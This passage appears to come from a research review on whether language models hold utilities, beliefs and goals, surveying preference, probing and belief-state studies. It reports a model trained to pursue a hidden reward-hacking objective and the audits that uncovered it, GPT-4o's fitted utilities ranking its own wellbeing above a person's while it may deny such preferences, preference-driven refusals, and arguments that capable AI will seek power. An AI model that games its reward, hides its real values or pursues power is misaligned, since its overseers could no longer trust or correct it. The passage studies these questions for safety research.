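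Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. To compare the value a model placed on lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve for each country showing how utility rose with the number of lives saved, then found the numbers at which two curves gave equal utility. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its fitted utilities also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people over another's.

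Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They have good evidence that consistent rankings appear as models grow, including some that probably no developer wanted, but much weaker evidence that these rankings guide what models do. A model could rank outcomes without pursuing any of them, just as a dog-show judge can rank dogs without wanting to own one. They also found that larger models' utilities are more alike, and suggested that this is because the models are trained on much the same text. If so, the models may have learned which outcomes people tend to write about with approval, which would produce a consistent ranking whether or not the models pursue anything.

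Other researchers have disputed even that the preferences are consistent. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, cite a 2025 study by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, who used trade-offs specific to AI systems and found that most models had no unified set of preferences. But Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models perform the tasks they chose and found several shared preferences, including for technical work over real estate and for explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. These preferences were stronger and more consistent in more capable models, which supports the trend that Mazeika and colleagues reported. Wang and colleagues add that training objectives do not explain many of the preferences, such as one for leisure.

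### Reordering the options and adding a worse one

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) looks more closely at which rational-choice rules language models follow. The researchers had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and answer with one letter. For the seven models with public weights, they read the scores for "A" and "B" directly. For most of the others, they estimated the probability of each answer by asking repeatedly.

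The models always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both. When the researchers gradually improved a portfolio, the models shifted smoothly from rejecting it to choosing it. Eleven of the twelve models avoided circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in at least 95 per cent of the sets of three portfolios that could reveal them. The twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did so in 86 per cent.

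The models did badly when the choice made no difference. Offered two identical portfolios, an unbiased model would give each letter half the probability. Nine of the twelve gave one letter more than 95 per cent on average, and among the models with public weights the favoured letter was nearly always the first. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias does no harm, since the portfolios are the same.

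The same bias can matter when the portfolios differ a little. Suppose a model's score favours portfolio X over Y by 1, and whichever portfolio comes first gets a bonus of 2. With X first, X leads by 3. With Y first, Y leads by 1. To remove the bonus, the researchers took half the difference between the two leads of the first option:

(3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1

This recovers the true preference for X, and most of the good results above depend on scores corrected this way. But in any single conversation, the model will probably pick whichever portfolio comes first. Although the corrected utilities describe a real regularity, they would mispredict the choice whenever Y was listed first.

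The other failure concerned irrelevant alternatives. Adding a third portfolio that is clearly worse than both others should leave the odds between those two unchanged, but it changed them for every model. On Buchanan and Foster's index, Llama 3.1 8B scored best at 0.92, meaning the odds shifted by a factor of about 1.2. Gemma 4 31B scored worst at 0.12, a factor of about 15. A shift of that size could reverse a preference of 3 to 1, but not one of 1,000 to 1. Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not. This is a problem for the Thurstonian method, which uses intensity to estimate the gaps between utilities. An exchange rate between lives depends on those gaps, so it deserves less trust than a simple ranking.

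Within this one task, a single number still summarised much of each model's behaviour. Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility of a portfolio as

utility = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²)

where β measures dislike of risk. It was positive for every model, and almost four times as high for Ministral 3 8B (0.0114) as for Qwen 3 8B (0.0031). Take a safe portfolio returning 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one returning 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. For Qwen the safe one is worth 5.6 and the risky one 8.8. For Ministral they are worth 4.4 and 0.1, so it should choose the safe one. The researchers were also able to train a chosen level of risk aversion into Llama 3.1 8B. They note, however, that the fitted preferences need not describe the models' behaviour outside this kind of choice.

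### Two wordings of one vote

Changing the wording can have a much larger effect than changing the order. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families a puzzle in which everyone alive votes for A or B. Anyone who votes A survives, while those who vote B die if B gets less than half the votes.

In one version of the prompt, choosing A means you survive, and choosing B means you die if too few others choose it. In the other version, if most people choose A, those who chose B die, and if most choose B, everyone survives. The consequences are identical except in an exact tie, which the second version doesn't cover. The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of trials with the first wording and 68.8 per cent with the second. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's moved only from 25 to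 35 per cent.

Utilities fitted to the models' answers under the first wording would have predicted their answers under the second badly. One could still describe the models as having stable utilities by supposing that the second wording changed their beliefs and not their values. Voting B helps other people only if the vote is close, and the second wording mentions that everyone might survive, which may lead a model to expect more votes for B. But nobody measured those beliefs, so anyone offering this explanation would be assuming them after the choice.

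The same problem affects preferences about fairness. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favoured equal splits when dividing money, and that their fitted dislike of inequality was stronger than that of people in similar experiments. But hiding the social context of the choice shifted the models away from equal splits.

### Offering a model what it prefers

All of these experiments test whether utilities predict further choices between described options. Predicting a different kind of behaviour is a harder test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly.

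They first repeated the standard procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved across various countries, religions and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and outcome type. By this standard, utility functions described the models' choices very well.

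Then they gave the models a writing competition. In one example from Ackerman's account, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a model had to write an essay in favour of replacing street parking with bike lanes. If the essay won, a sponsor would pay for a conservation project that would save 60 giant pandas. The same model wrote another essay on the topic for an outcome from the bottom third of its ranking. Three other language models compared the two essays without knowing which outcome each was written for. The researchers did the same with grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese, for a total of 8,400 pairs.

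A test like this needs tasks on which a model can do better if it tries harder. Mathematics, science and coding benchmarks were unsuitable because urging the models on did not raise their scores, as it did on the writing tasks. The table shows how often the judges preferred the text written under the first condition in each comparison, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | 95 per cent interval |
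|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Highly ranked outcome against money for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" against "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference. It did not reliably improve performance in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the plea for effort reliably improved performance in 25. The interval allows for a small effect of three or four percentage points, which is still far below the effect of the plea.

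Zhou and Ackerman checked several ways in which the test might have missed a real motive. If the rewards were too weak, larger gaps in utility should have produced more wins, but they did not. The models did no better when they could save 1,000 human lives than when nothing was at stake. Letting them reason before writing their essays did not help. They were capable of improving, since they wrote better when urged to.

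After removing outright refusals, the researchers found that models did write worse when winning would do harm, such as by providing money for research on biological weapons. Ackerman also mentions a sign of this in the main experiment. Where the gap in utility was greatest, the preferred side won more often, but only for policies, and apparently because the models wrote worse for policies they ranked very low.

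Zhou and Ackerman infer that elicited preferences are not desires of the kind that motivate people and animals, and that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Their result supports the first inference for the models and tasks they tested. Cost kept them from testing the most capable models, and they accept that such desires could appear elsewhere.

### Advice, refusals and persistence

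The second part of their inference is less convincing, because preferences can affect users without making a model work harder. Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested five unnamed leading models on 72 possible donation recipients. They fitted a ranking of the recipients to each model's stated preferences, then asked the model in separate conversations which of two recipients a user should give money to.

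The models' advice matched their preferences very closely, with a rank correlation between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. When the model had to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91. These correlations are high, but the test was fairly easy because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I support?" are almost the same question. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged models to give their own view. Still, anyone who asks for such advice will get the model's preferences along with it, which is a practical reason to care about those preferences.

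Refusals are better evidence, because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused more often when they ranked the recipients low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. When three of the models refused questions about the recipients they ranked highest, they nearly always gave the reason that giving is a personal decision, but they gave that reason only 51 to 61 per cent of the time for the recipients they ranked lowest.

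The pattern mostly disappeared on ordinary work. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no relationship. In the clearest case, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred, or about 64 extra correct answers out of 9,427. On longer tasks that required web searches, programming or hacking exercises, no model did reliably better for recipients it preferred. These longer tests used only ten recipients per model, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

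Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences when a user needs something done. If so, the preferences might return in ambiguous situations or in models with less of this training. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text, which produce steady rankings and little else. The researchers suggest comparing models with different amounts of helpfulness training to distinguish between the two explanations.

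In at least one case, the recipient seems to affect how hard a model tries. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, the models' persistence depended on who would receive the money. A preference among recipients would explain this and would also be compatible with the writing competition, which measured the quality of a finished text, not how long a model kept going.

Preferences about tasks are harder to interpret than preferences about recipients. A reader of Ackerman's account cited a paper in which models' reports of their motivation matched their choices. Ackerman replied that a model that says it likes a task may in effect be predicting that it will do the task well. This could also explain some of the preferences that Wang and colleagues found. The writing competition avoids this problem because the task stays the same and only the reward changes.

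### From questionnaires to games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested both kinds of transfer, from questionnaires to games and from one game to another, on the same three mid-sized models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B). The questionnaires were 15 sets of choices about sharing money and protecting the environment, most of them established tests for people.

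The three games are social dilemmas, in which private gain conflicts with the common good. In one, players contribute to a shared fund. In another, they must together contribute enough to avoid the risk of a loss. In the third, they draw on a resource that can run out. The prompt reveals the fixed rule that the other player follows, so uncertainty about the rule cannot explain a selfish move.

Abels and colleagues described preferences in both settings with one utility function:

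utility ∝ M × [(1 − a) × own money + a × partner's money] − Q × gap between the two + V × environmental benefit

M, Q and V are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the share of M that applies to the partner's money. They also estimated how the model falls short of maximising this utility, for example by ignoring later rounds, repeating its last move or choosing at random.

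In the questionnaires, *a* was about one half for all three models, meaning that they cared about the partner's money as much as their own. In the games it was close to zero. Suppose that each token paid into the shared fund returns 0.6 to the player and 0.8 to the partner. Contributing one token then costs the player 0.4 and gives the partner 0.8. Leaving equality and the environment aside, the two values of *a* give opposite advice:

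with a = 0.5: 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.2, so contribute

with a = 0.05: 0.95 × (−0.4) + 0.05 × 0.8 = −0.34, so keep the token

The models' concern for the environment was also much lower in the games. To see whether this affected behaviour, the researchers used the questionnaire results to predict moves in the last round. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. Bad planning cannot explain this, because there is no future to plan for in the last round. The models may draw on what people write about fairness when asked about sharing money, but on what people write about winning when they play a game.

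Predictions transferred better between games. Abels and colleagues fitted preferences and errors in one game and used them unchanged to predict moves in another. In this test, each model was instructed what to value, such as only the environment or only its own earnings. The researchers compared their predictions with those of a perfect planner that pursued exactly those values. The fitted description usually predicted the next move at least as accurately as the planner did. It always did so for the game about avoiding a loss, and was slightly less accurate in a few of the other transfers.

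This is a success for a rational-agent description, with some limits. The prompts for both games included the instruction, so this shared text may account for much of the consistency between them. The perfect planner is also a weak baseline on some measures, because it hardly allows for mistakes and a single unexpected move counts heavily against it. The instructions also carried over unevenly. Models told to care only about the environment gave it a fitted weight of 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss but 0.42 in the game about a shared resource. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from errors, the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. A description that mistakes some errors for preferences can still predict moves in a similar game, as long as the errors and preferences occur together there too.

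A related approach fits utilities to a model's decisions but measures its beliefs separately. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model how likely each possibility is and what it would do, then work out how bad each kind of error would have to be for that decision to be the best one. If a model puts the chance of an illness at 30 per cent and recommends treatment, that choice is best only if a missed illness is at least 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Provided the model acts on the probability it states, the describer cannot change the assumed beliefs to make different utilities fit. Researchers can then use the fitted utilities to check whether the model's decisions consistently serve one goal.

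### What a failed transfer test can mean

When a model works no better for an outcome it prefers, the simplest explanation is that it has no motive to bring that outcome about. It can rank pandas above cockroaches without the ranking affecting how it writes. But the model could also have a motive that operates only in some settings, or the test could be poor.

The findings about donations would fit a motive confined to one setting. Preferences shaped advice and refusals, and possibly persistence in a task that led to a donation, but hardly affected how models answered reading questions. A description limited to advice can still be informative, because it predicts which charities a model will recommend to a new user. It doesn't justify predictions about what the model would do if it controlled a charity's bank account.

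The test could also be poor because the models doubt that the reward is real. A reader of Ackerman's account objected that the models can probably tell the competition is fake. A model might care a lot about pandas without believing that an essay about parking will save any. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes did change behaviour when presented in the same kind of prompt, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning.

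Doubt would in any case have to be strong. Suppose a model thinks there is one chance in 100 that the sponsor exists, and that extra care would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. Taking that care makes the rescue more likely by

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

An expected-utility maximiser that wanted the pandas to live, and lost nothing by writing carefully, would take that chance. So partial doubt explains the result only if something counteracts the incentive, such as a trained habit of writing essays of a standard length and style. In that case, the effect should grow as the reward becomes more believable. Researchers could test this by giving the model a payment tool whose results it can check.

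Ackerman's reply about harmful outcomes is less convincing than it looks. Developers train models to avoid helping with biological weapons, so a model may write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes the sponsor is real. Because winning always led to the harm, the experiment cannot distinguish a reaction to the words from concern about the consequence. Researchers could instead tell the model that the sponsor will fund the weapons only if its essay loses. A model that cares about the consequence and believes the prompt should then write better than usual, while one that only reacts to the words should still write worse.

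## What internal representations add to behavioural evidence

A robot that always turns left may be heading for the exit or following the wall, and a medical AI that chooses well in training may hold either of two beliefs about a second drug. In each case, the behaviour observed so far fits both explanations, but the system's internal activity might fit only one. Researchers can record everything a network computes and alter any part of it, which they cannot do with a person. They can check whether some part of the activity varies as the supposed belief or goal should, and whether altering that part changes behaviour as that belief or goal implies.

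### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each activation *a* a weight *w* and adds up the results, plus a constant *c*:

estimate = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + c

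To find out whether the robot's network represents which side the exit is on, researchers could record its activations in several hundred runs, fit the probe's weights on some of the runs and test it on the others. If the probe is nearly always right in the test runs, the activations contain information about the exit's side.

A network may make no use of information that a probe can read from it. A probe could detect a red door from the raw pixels of a robot's camera, even though the camera has no beliefs about doors. Information that enters a network often remains readable in later layers whether or not anything depends on it.

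Intervening on a representation tests whether the system uses it. In the common method of activation patching, researchers record activations from a run with the exit on the right, then overwrite the same activations during a run with the exit on the left. If the robot now turns right, its choice depended on what they overwrote. As a control, they should also copy activations from a run that differs only in the colour of the ceiling, and the robot should still turn left. The patch must also be small, because overwriting all the activations just replays the other run.

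An expected-utility description makes a more precise prediction. Suppose a walker takes an umbrella only when the estimated chance of rain is above 0.5. If researchers could set the activity that encodes this estimate to 0.6 and then to 0.4, the walker should take the umbrella the first time and leave it the second.

### Belief states in small networks

The clearest evidence about beliefs comes from artificial data for which researchers can calculate the exact posterior. Suppose a process repeats three steps forever: it prints 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point must infer which step comes next. The probabilities the observer should assign to the three steps are called the belief state.

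After "01", the observer knows that the coin toss is next. After "10", the next step is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit has a one in two chance of being 0 in both cases, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a one in four chance of being 0 in the second. A good predictor therefore has to keep track of more than the probabilities for the next digit.

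In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small transformers trained on data of this general kind. One process had three hidden states. A belief about which state the process is in consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The beliefs that Bayes' rule can produce form a fractal in this triangle. The researchers trained the network only on the tokens, not the hidden states, but a linear probe on its 64 final-layer activations recovered the fractal, including for inputs not used to fit the probe.

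When the researchers paired the beliefs with the wrong inputs, the probe put every point in the middle of the triangle. The pattern also appeared gradually during training, although an untrained network receives the same tokens, so the probe was not just recovering the input.

For that process, however, the next-token prediction alone determines the belief. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which outputs two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. The probe could still distinguish these states using all the layers together, though not using any single layer.

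A transformer can predict well without representing beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues mention one, built by hand, that solves the second task perfectly. If a linear probe finds no beliefs in a network, that is therefore weak evidence that the network has none.

The 2024 study did not test whether the networks used what the probe found. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) traced the updating to particular circuits in the attention mechanism, which transfers information between tokens. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues then intervened. They trained small transformers on the outputs of two random machines that respond to each other, and found a separate region of activity for the beliefs about each machine.

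Researchers overwrote a network's beliefs about one machine with beliefs from a different sequence and left the rest unchanged. Bayes' rule gives an exact prediction for this artificial combination of beliefs. The replacement moved the network's output about 98 per cent of the way from its original value to that prediction. Blending the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions, as expected if the network computes with probabilities. Some other processes could not be steered effectively in this way.

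For these networks, the third and strongest claim about Bayesian agents is well supported where it concerns beliefs. The networks contain something that varies with the posterior and determines their predictions. They have no utility function to combine it with, because they only predict.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) gave the name "Bayesian wind tunnels" to tasks that have a known posterior and far too many possibilities for a network to memorise. Like the wind tunnels engineers use to test wings, these tasks provide controlled conditions.

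In one task, a secret code pairs each of 20 symbols with a different one of 20 outputs, so there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes. The network sees some of the pairs and predicts the output for a new symbol. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, each with a probability of one quarter, so the correct uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average.

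This result is not very impressive, because the rule "cross off the outputs already seen and treat the rest alike" gives exactly the same answers. The second task has no such shortcut. Each sequence comes from a new process with five hidden states, and the network has to update its probabilities for the current state after every observation. The transformer's average error was 0.000075 bits over 20 observations, the length used in training, and 0.029 bits over 50. An older type of network, the LSTM, did about as well as transformers on the codes but had an error of 0.41 bits on the hidden states, so the second task is a much better test.

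The continued accuracy on longer sequences is a modest test of transfer. To find out what that accuracy depended on, Agarwal and colleagues trained a version without attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits over 50 observations. Two networks can therefore look almost equally Bayesian under training conditions but behave very differently outside them because of a visible difference in their architecture.

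Removing any single layer of the code-solving network raised its error more than tenfold. This shows that every layer matters, but not that any layer represents a belief. The patch by Ehrlich and colleagues is stronger evidence because they predicted what the network would do, not just that it would do worse.

### How far this reaches towards large models

The networks in these experiments are thousands of times smaller than commercial language models, and they were trained on data from the same processes used to test them. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary open models, the largest with nine billion parameters. They gave each model 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", generated by a process with hidden states, and no explanation. They used 40 processes, 30 of which were newly designed and so unlikely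 to be in any training data.

Linear probes recovered the belief states well. At the best layer, R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for, was between 0.83 and 0.99. Patching and steering changed the activity that the probes had identified. The predictions stayed about as good as before when the new activity encoded the right belief, but became much worse when it encoded an unrelated one.

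Even so, the models apparently did not use some of the information that the probes found. Qwen3.5-9B, the model studied most closely, typically predicted about as well as an ideal observer who remembers only the last three to five letters. Probes that read predictions from inside the models usually did better than the models' own final output. A probe could also recover the beliefs appropriate to a process with different parameters more accurately than would be possible from the true beliefs alone. The activations therefore seem to hold general information about the sequence, which a probe can use to construct more than one set of beliefs.

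*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives a plainer example of information that a model does not need. The researchers gave models short lists of words labelled positive or negative and found a direction in the models' activity that tracked uncertainty as the examples accumulated. They then removed this direction at five layers of Pythia-410M, a small open model. Activity along it hardly tracked uncertainty afterwards, but the accuracy of the model's stated uncertainty changed by less than 1 per cent. The model may store the same information elsewhere. Still, anyone who had found the direction without testing its removal would have called it the model's degree of belief.

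The evidence for belief states now extends to models of moderate size reading meaningless letters. For ordinary language, researchers have no known posterior to compare a model's internal activity with, so they have to search for belief-like activity without knowing what it should look like. This gives them much more freedom in deciding what counts as finding it.

### Free probes and free priors

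Someone who can choose a prior after hearing a doctor's report can make any report look correct. Linear probes have a similar problem when they have more weights than training examples, because they can normally fit any set of numbers exactly, including random ones. Qwen3.5-9B has 4,096 activations per layer for each token, and Balcells and colleagues fitted their probes to 1,000 positions. A perfect fit to those positions would not have shown that the activations encoded beliefs, so the researchers scored the probes on 4,000 other positions, where probes trained on shuffled beliefs failed.

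Testing on new data is not always enough, because a powerful probe can compute the answer itself. If the activations contain a picture of a maze, a large enough probe could learn to solve mazes, and would then find the shortest route even if the network had never planned one. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. Researchers assign each word an arbitrary label, train the same kind of probe to recover it, and measure how much better the probe does on the real property. If it does equally well on both, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to learn.

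Interventions need controls too, as Levinson (2026) found in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. Levinson searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for activity shaped like a set of beliefs, using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into many components, each active for a limited range of inputs. Levinson grouped related components and kept 13 groups whose activity seemed to form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. For comparison, Levinson also grouped components at random and kept the three groups that passed the same screening.

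If a group encodes a belief, its position within the shape should predict the next token better than any one component does. Five of the 13 real groups passed this test, and none of the random groups did. Levinson then pushed the activity towards a chosen corner of the shape and had another model judge whether the text changed as expected. The eight real groups that were clear enough to test scored between 0.12 and 0.42, while the random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36. Without the random groups for comparison, all eight positive scores would have looked like confirmation. Only one real group passed the prediction test and also scored higher than every random group on the second test. That group seems to track whether a passage is in the first or the third person, and Levinson treats the result as preliminary evidence.

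Predictions made in advance are the best protection, just as they are for priors. Ehrlich and colleagues predicted from their theory that hiding the outputs of one machine should make the network's internal representation more complicated, even though the network then has less to predict. An ideal predictor's beliefs would go from 8 dimensions to about 22. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation in the networks' representations rose from 16 to 27 on average, and it rose in all ten comparisons. The exact figures did not match, but the predicted increase was surprising and could easily have failed to appear.

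### A map inside a grid-walking model

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes in their study of GPT-OSS-20B, the model that sometimes picked up a useless key on its way to a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. It chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79 per cent of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Its accuracy also fell as the researchers added walls, from 100 per cent in open grids to 67 per cent in mazes.

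A model with a fixed habit, such as preferring to go right, should do worse when the grid is rotated. Arghal and colleagues rotated and reflected the grids, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference across 300 pairs of grids. When a locked door made the key necessary, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when two routes were equally short and only one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. The model seems to favour routes with keys, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

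The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from activations recorded just before and just after the model wrote out its reasoning. A linear probe identified only 39 per cent of the squares on 11-by-11 grids, while a more flexible one reached 76 per cent. The resulting map usually put the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it showed the walls poorly. Accuracy fell from about 75 per cent before the reasoning to about 60 per cent after it.

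Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It predicted the first move correctly 42 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. It did worse on plans of that length after the reasoning. Larger probes did not consistently do better, which is some evidence that the probe was not solving the maze itself. The improvement for the first move is less informative, because the model has usually written down its choice of that move by the end of its reasoning.

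On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. They are right to ask whether the map explains the model's mistakes, but the answer is uncertain. In open space, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so many wrong moves would also be right on a map with random errors. The researchers would need to know how many to interpret the 58 per cent figure.

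Over all moves, the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than the decoded map did (87 per cent against 83 per cent, averaged over grid sizes). The map did better than the real grid once the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal. But each extra candidate lets more moves count as correct, so the number of candidates is another free parameter.

The interventions did not settle whether the model uses the information that the probes read. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once did, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where the model stores its map. The information may be spread across layers, as Arghal and colleagues suggest,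 or the probes may have read something that the model does not use.

A more selective intervention could show why the model takes the useless key. It may value keys, or it may wrongly represent a locked door on the route. If researchers could find and correct that representation, the model should leave the key alone if the error was the reason it took the key, but should still fetch it if it values keys.

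### Plans and planted objectives

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a smaller network that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network had no built-in planning procedure. For each square, linear probes could read the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these formed a plan for moves the network had yet to make. When the researchers altered the plan inside the network, its behaviour changed to match.

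During training, such plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computing time before it moved. We would expect this from a system that plans, whereas a system that only reacts to the board has no obvious use for the extra time. A plan shows how the network will try to solve this puzzle, but it is not a utility function, because it does not show what the network would pursue in a game with different rules.

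A method for finding a system's goal is easier to judge when the goal is already known. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built such a system for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers by predicting which ones people will like. The researchers taught a language model about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The language model also exploited flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting. It had learned something more general than the particular exploits it was trained on, roughly "do whatever reward models score highly".

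Four teams investigated the model without knowing its planted objective, and three of them discovered it. Those three used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. This suggests that access beyond conversation helps, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the network's internals, so their success does not show how much the internals contributed. The planted objective was also a single goal that the researchers could describe in a sentence. A goal that ordinary training produced by accident might be harder to describe, and investigators would have no known answer to check their findings against.

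### When does a representation count as a belief or a goal?

A component that is active whenever the text mentions red doors represents red doors in some sense, but that activity alone doesn't show whether the system believes there is a red door ahead, wants to reach one, or is merely reading about one. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should aim to identify attitudes such as belief and desire along with their full content, for example the belief *that the exit is on the left*. Ideally, researchers would have a running log of a system's attitudes, which Chalmers calls thought logging.

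Current methods do not yet achieve this. A probe can find only what researchers chose to look for, which is usually a topic or a quantity rather than an attitude. For instance, the map in GPT-OSS-20B marks a "goal" square, but the prompt had told the model where that square was. The mark is evidence of a belief about the grid, but not of a desire to reach the square. Evidence of that desire would have to come from how the model uses the map.

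Drawing on David Hume, Wu (2026) argues in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that a person can follow the consequences of a supposition without believing it, so correct predictions from a posterior do not by themselves establish belief. A model that reads 20,000 letters and tracks their hidden source may also be following a supposition without believing it. One test is whether the same representation also guides its bets, its advice and its answers to direct questions.

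Interpretationists give internal evidence a smaller role. They hold that having beliefs and desires consists largely in behaving in ways that those beliefs and desires make sense of. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply this approach to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* On this view, if a model reliably acts as a helpful assistant would, a probe's failure to find "wanting to help" at layer 15 is no strong reason to deny that the model wants to help. People successfully attributed beliefs to one another for thousands of years without knowing anything about neurons.

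This disagreement matters more for what the words mean than for prediction. An interpretationist cares about what a system would do in every situation, including untried ones, and internal evidence can help predict that. Someone who thinks beliefs are internal states still has to show that those states affect behaviour, because a state that didn't would be no different from the unused direction in Pythia-410M.

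Neither view removes the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found in behaviour. If researchers find that a chess program computes a number for each move and always plays the move with the highest number, they can test what raises it. But they could still describe that number as either a reward the program seeks or a penalty it is bad at avoiding, because the program computes the same thing under either description.

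## Do capable AI systems pursue one consistent goal?

Worries about advanced AI usually concern systems that keep a single goal across many situations and gather power to achieve it. A chatbot that ranks charities consistently but works no harder for its favourites doesn't fit this description and is not an obvious danger. Some researchers have argued that capable systems will tend to fit the description simply because inconsistency is wasteful. The four steps of their argument have different kinds of support.

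| Step | Support | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable systems avoid wasteful inconsistency | empirical | Self-defeating choices become rarer as systems become more capable |
| 2. Systems that avoid it act as expected-utility maximisers | a theorem, but only given further conditions | One set of utilities fits all of a system's choices |
| 3. Their utilities concern future outcomes | empirical | The system changes its methods when circumstances change, but aims for the same result |
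| 4. Most such utilities make power useful | a theorem about idealised agents | The system tends to keep more outcomes within its reach |

As Shah observes, any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the third step needs separate support. The second step is also weaker than it looks.

### Avoiding waste without a utility function

People often defend the second step by citing "coherence theorems". These supposedly prove that an agent must either act as an expected-utility maximiser or risk following a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reviewed the cited results and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not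 its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it shows that a policy avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

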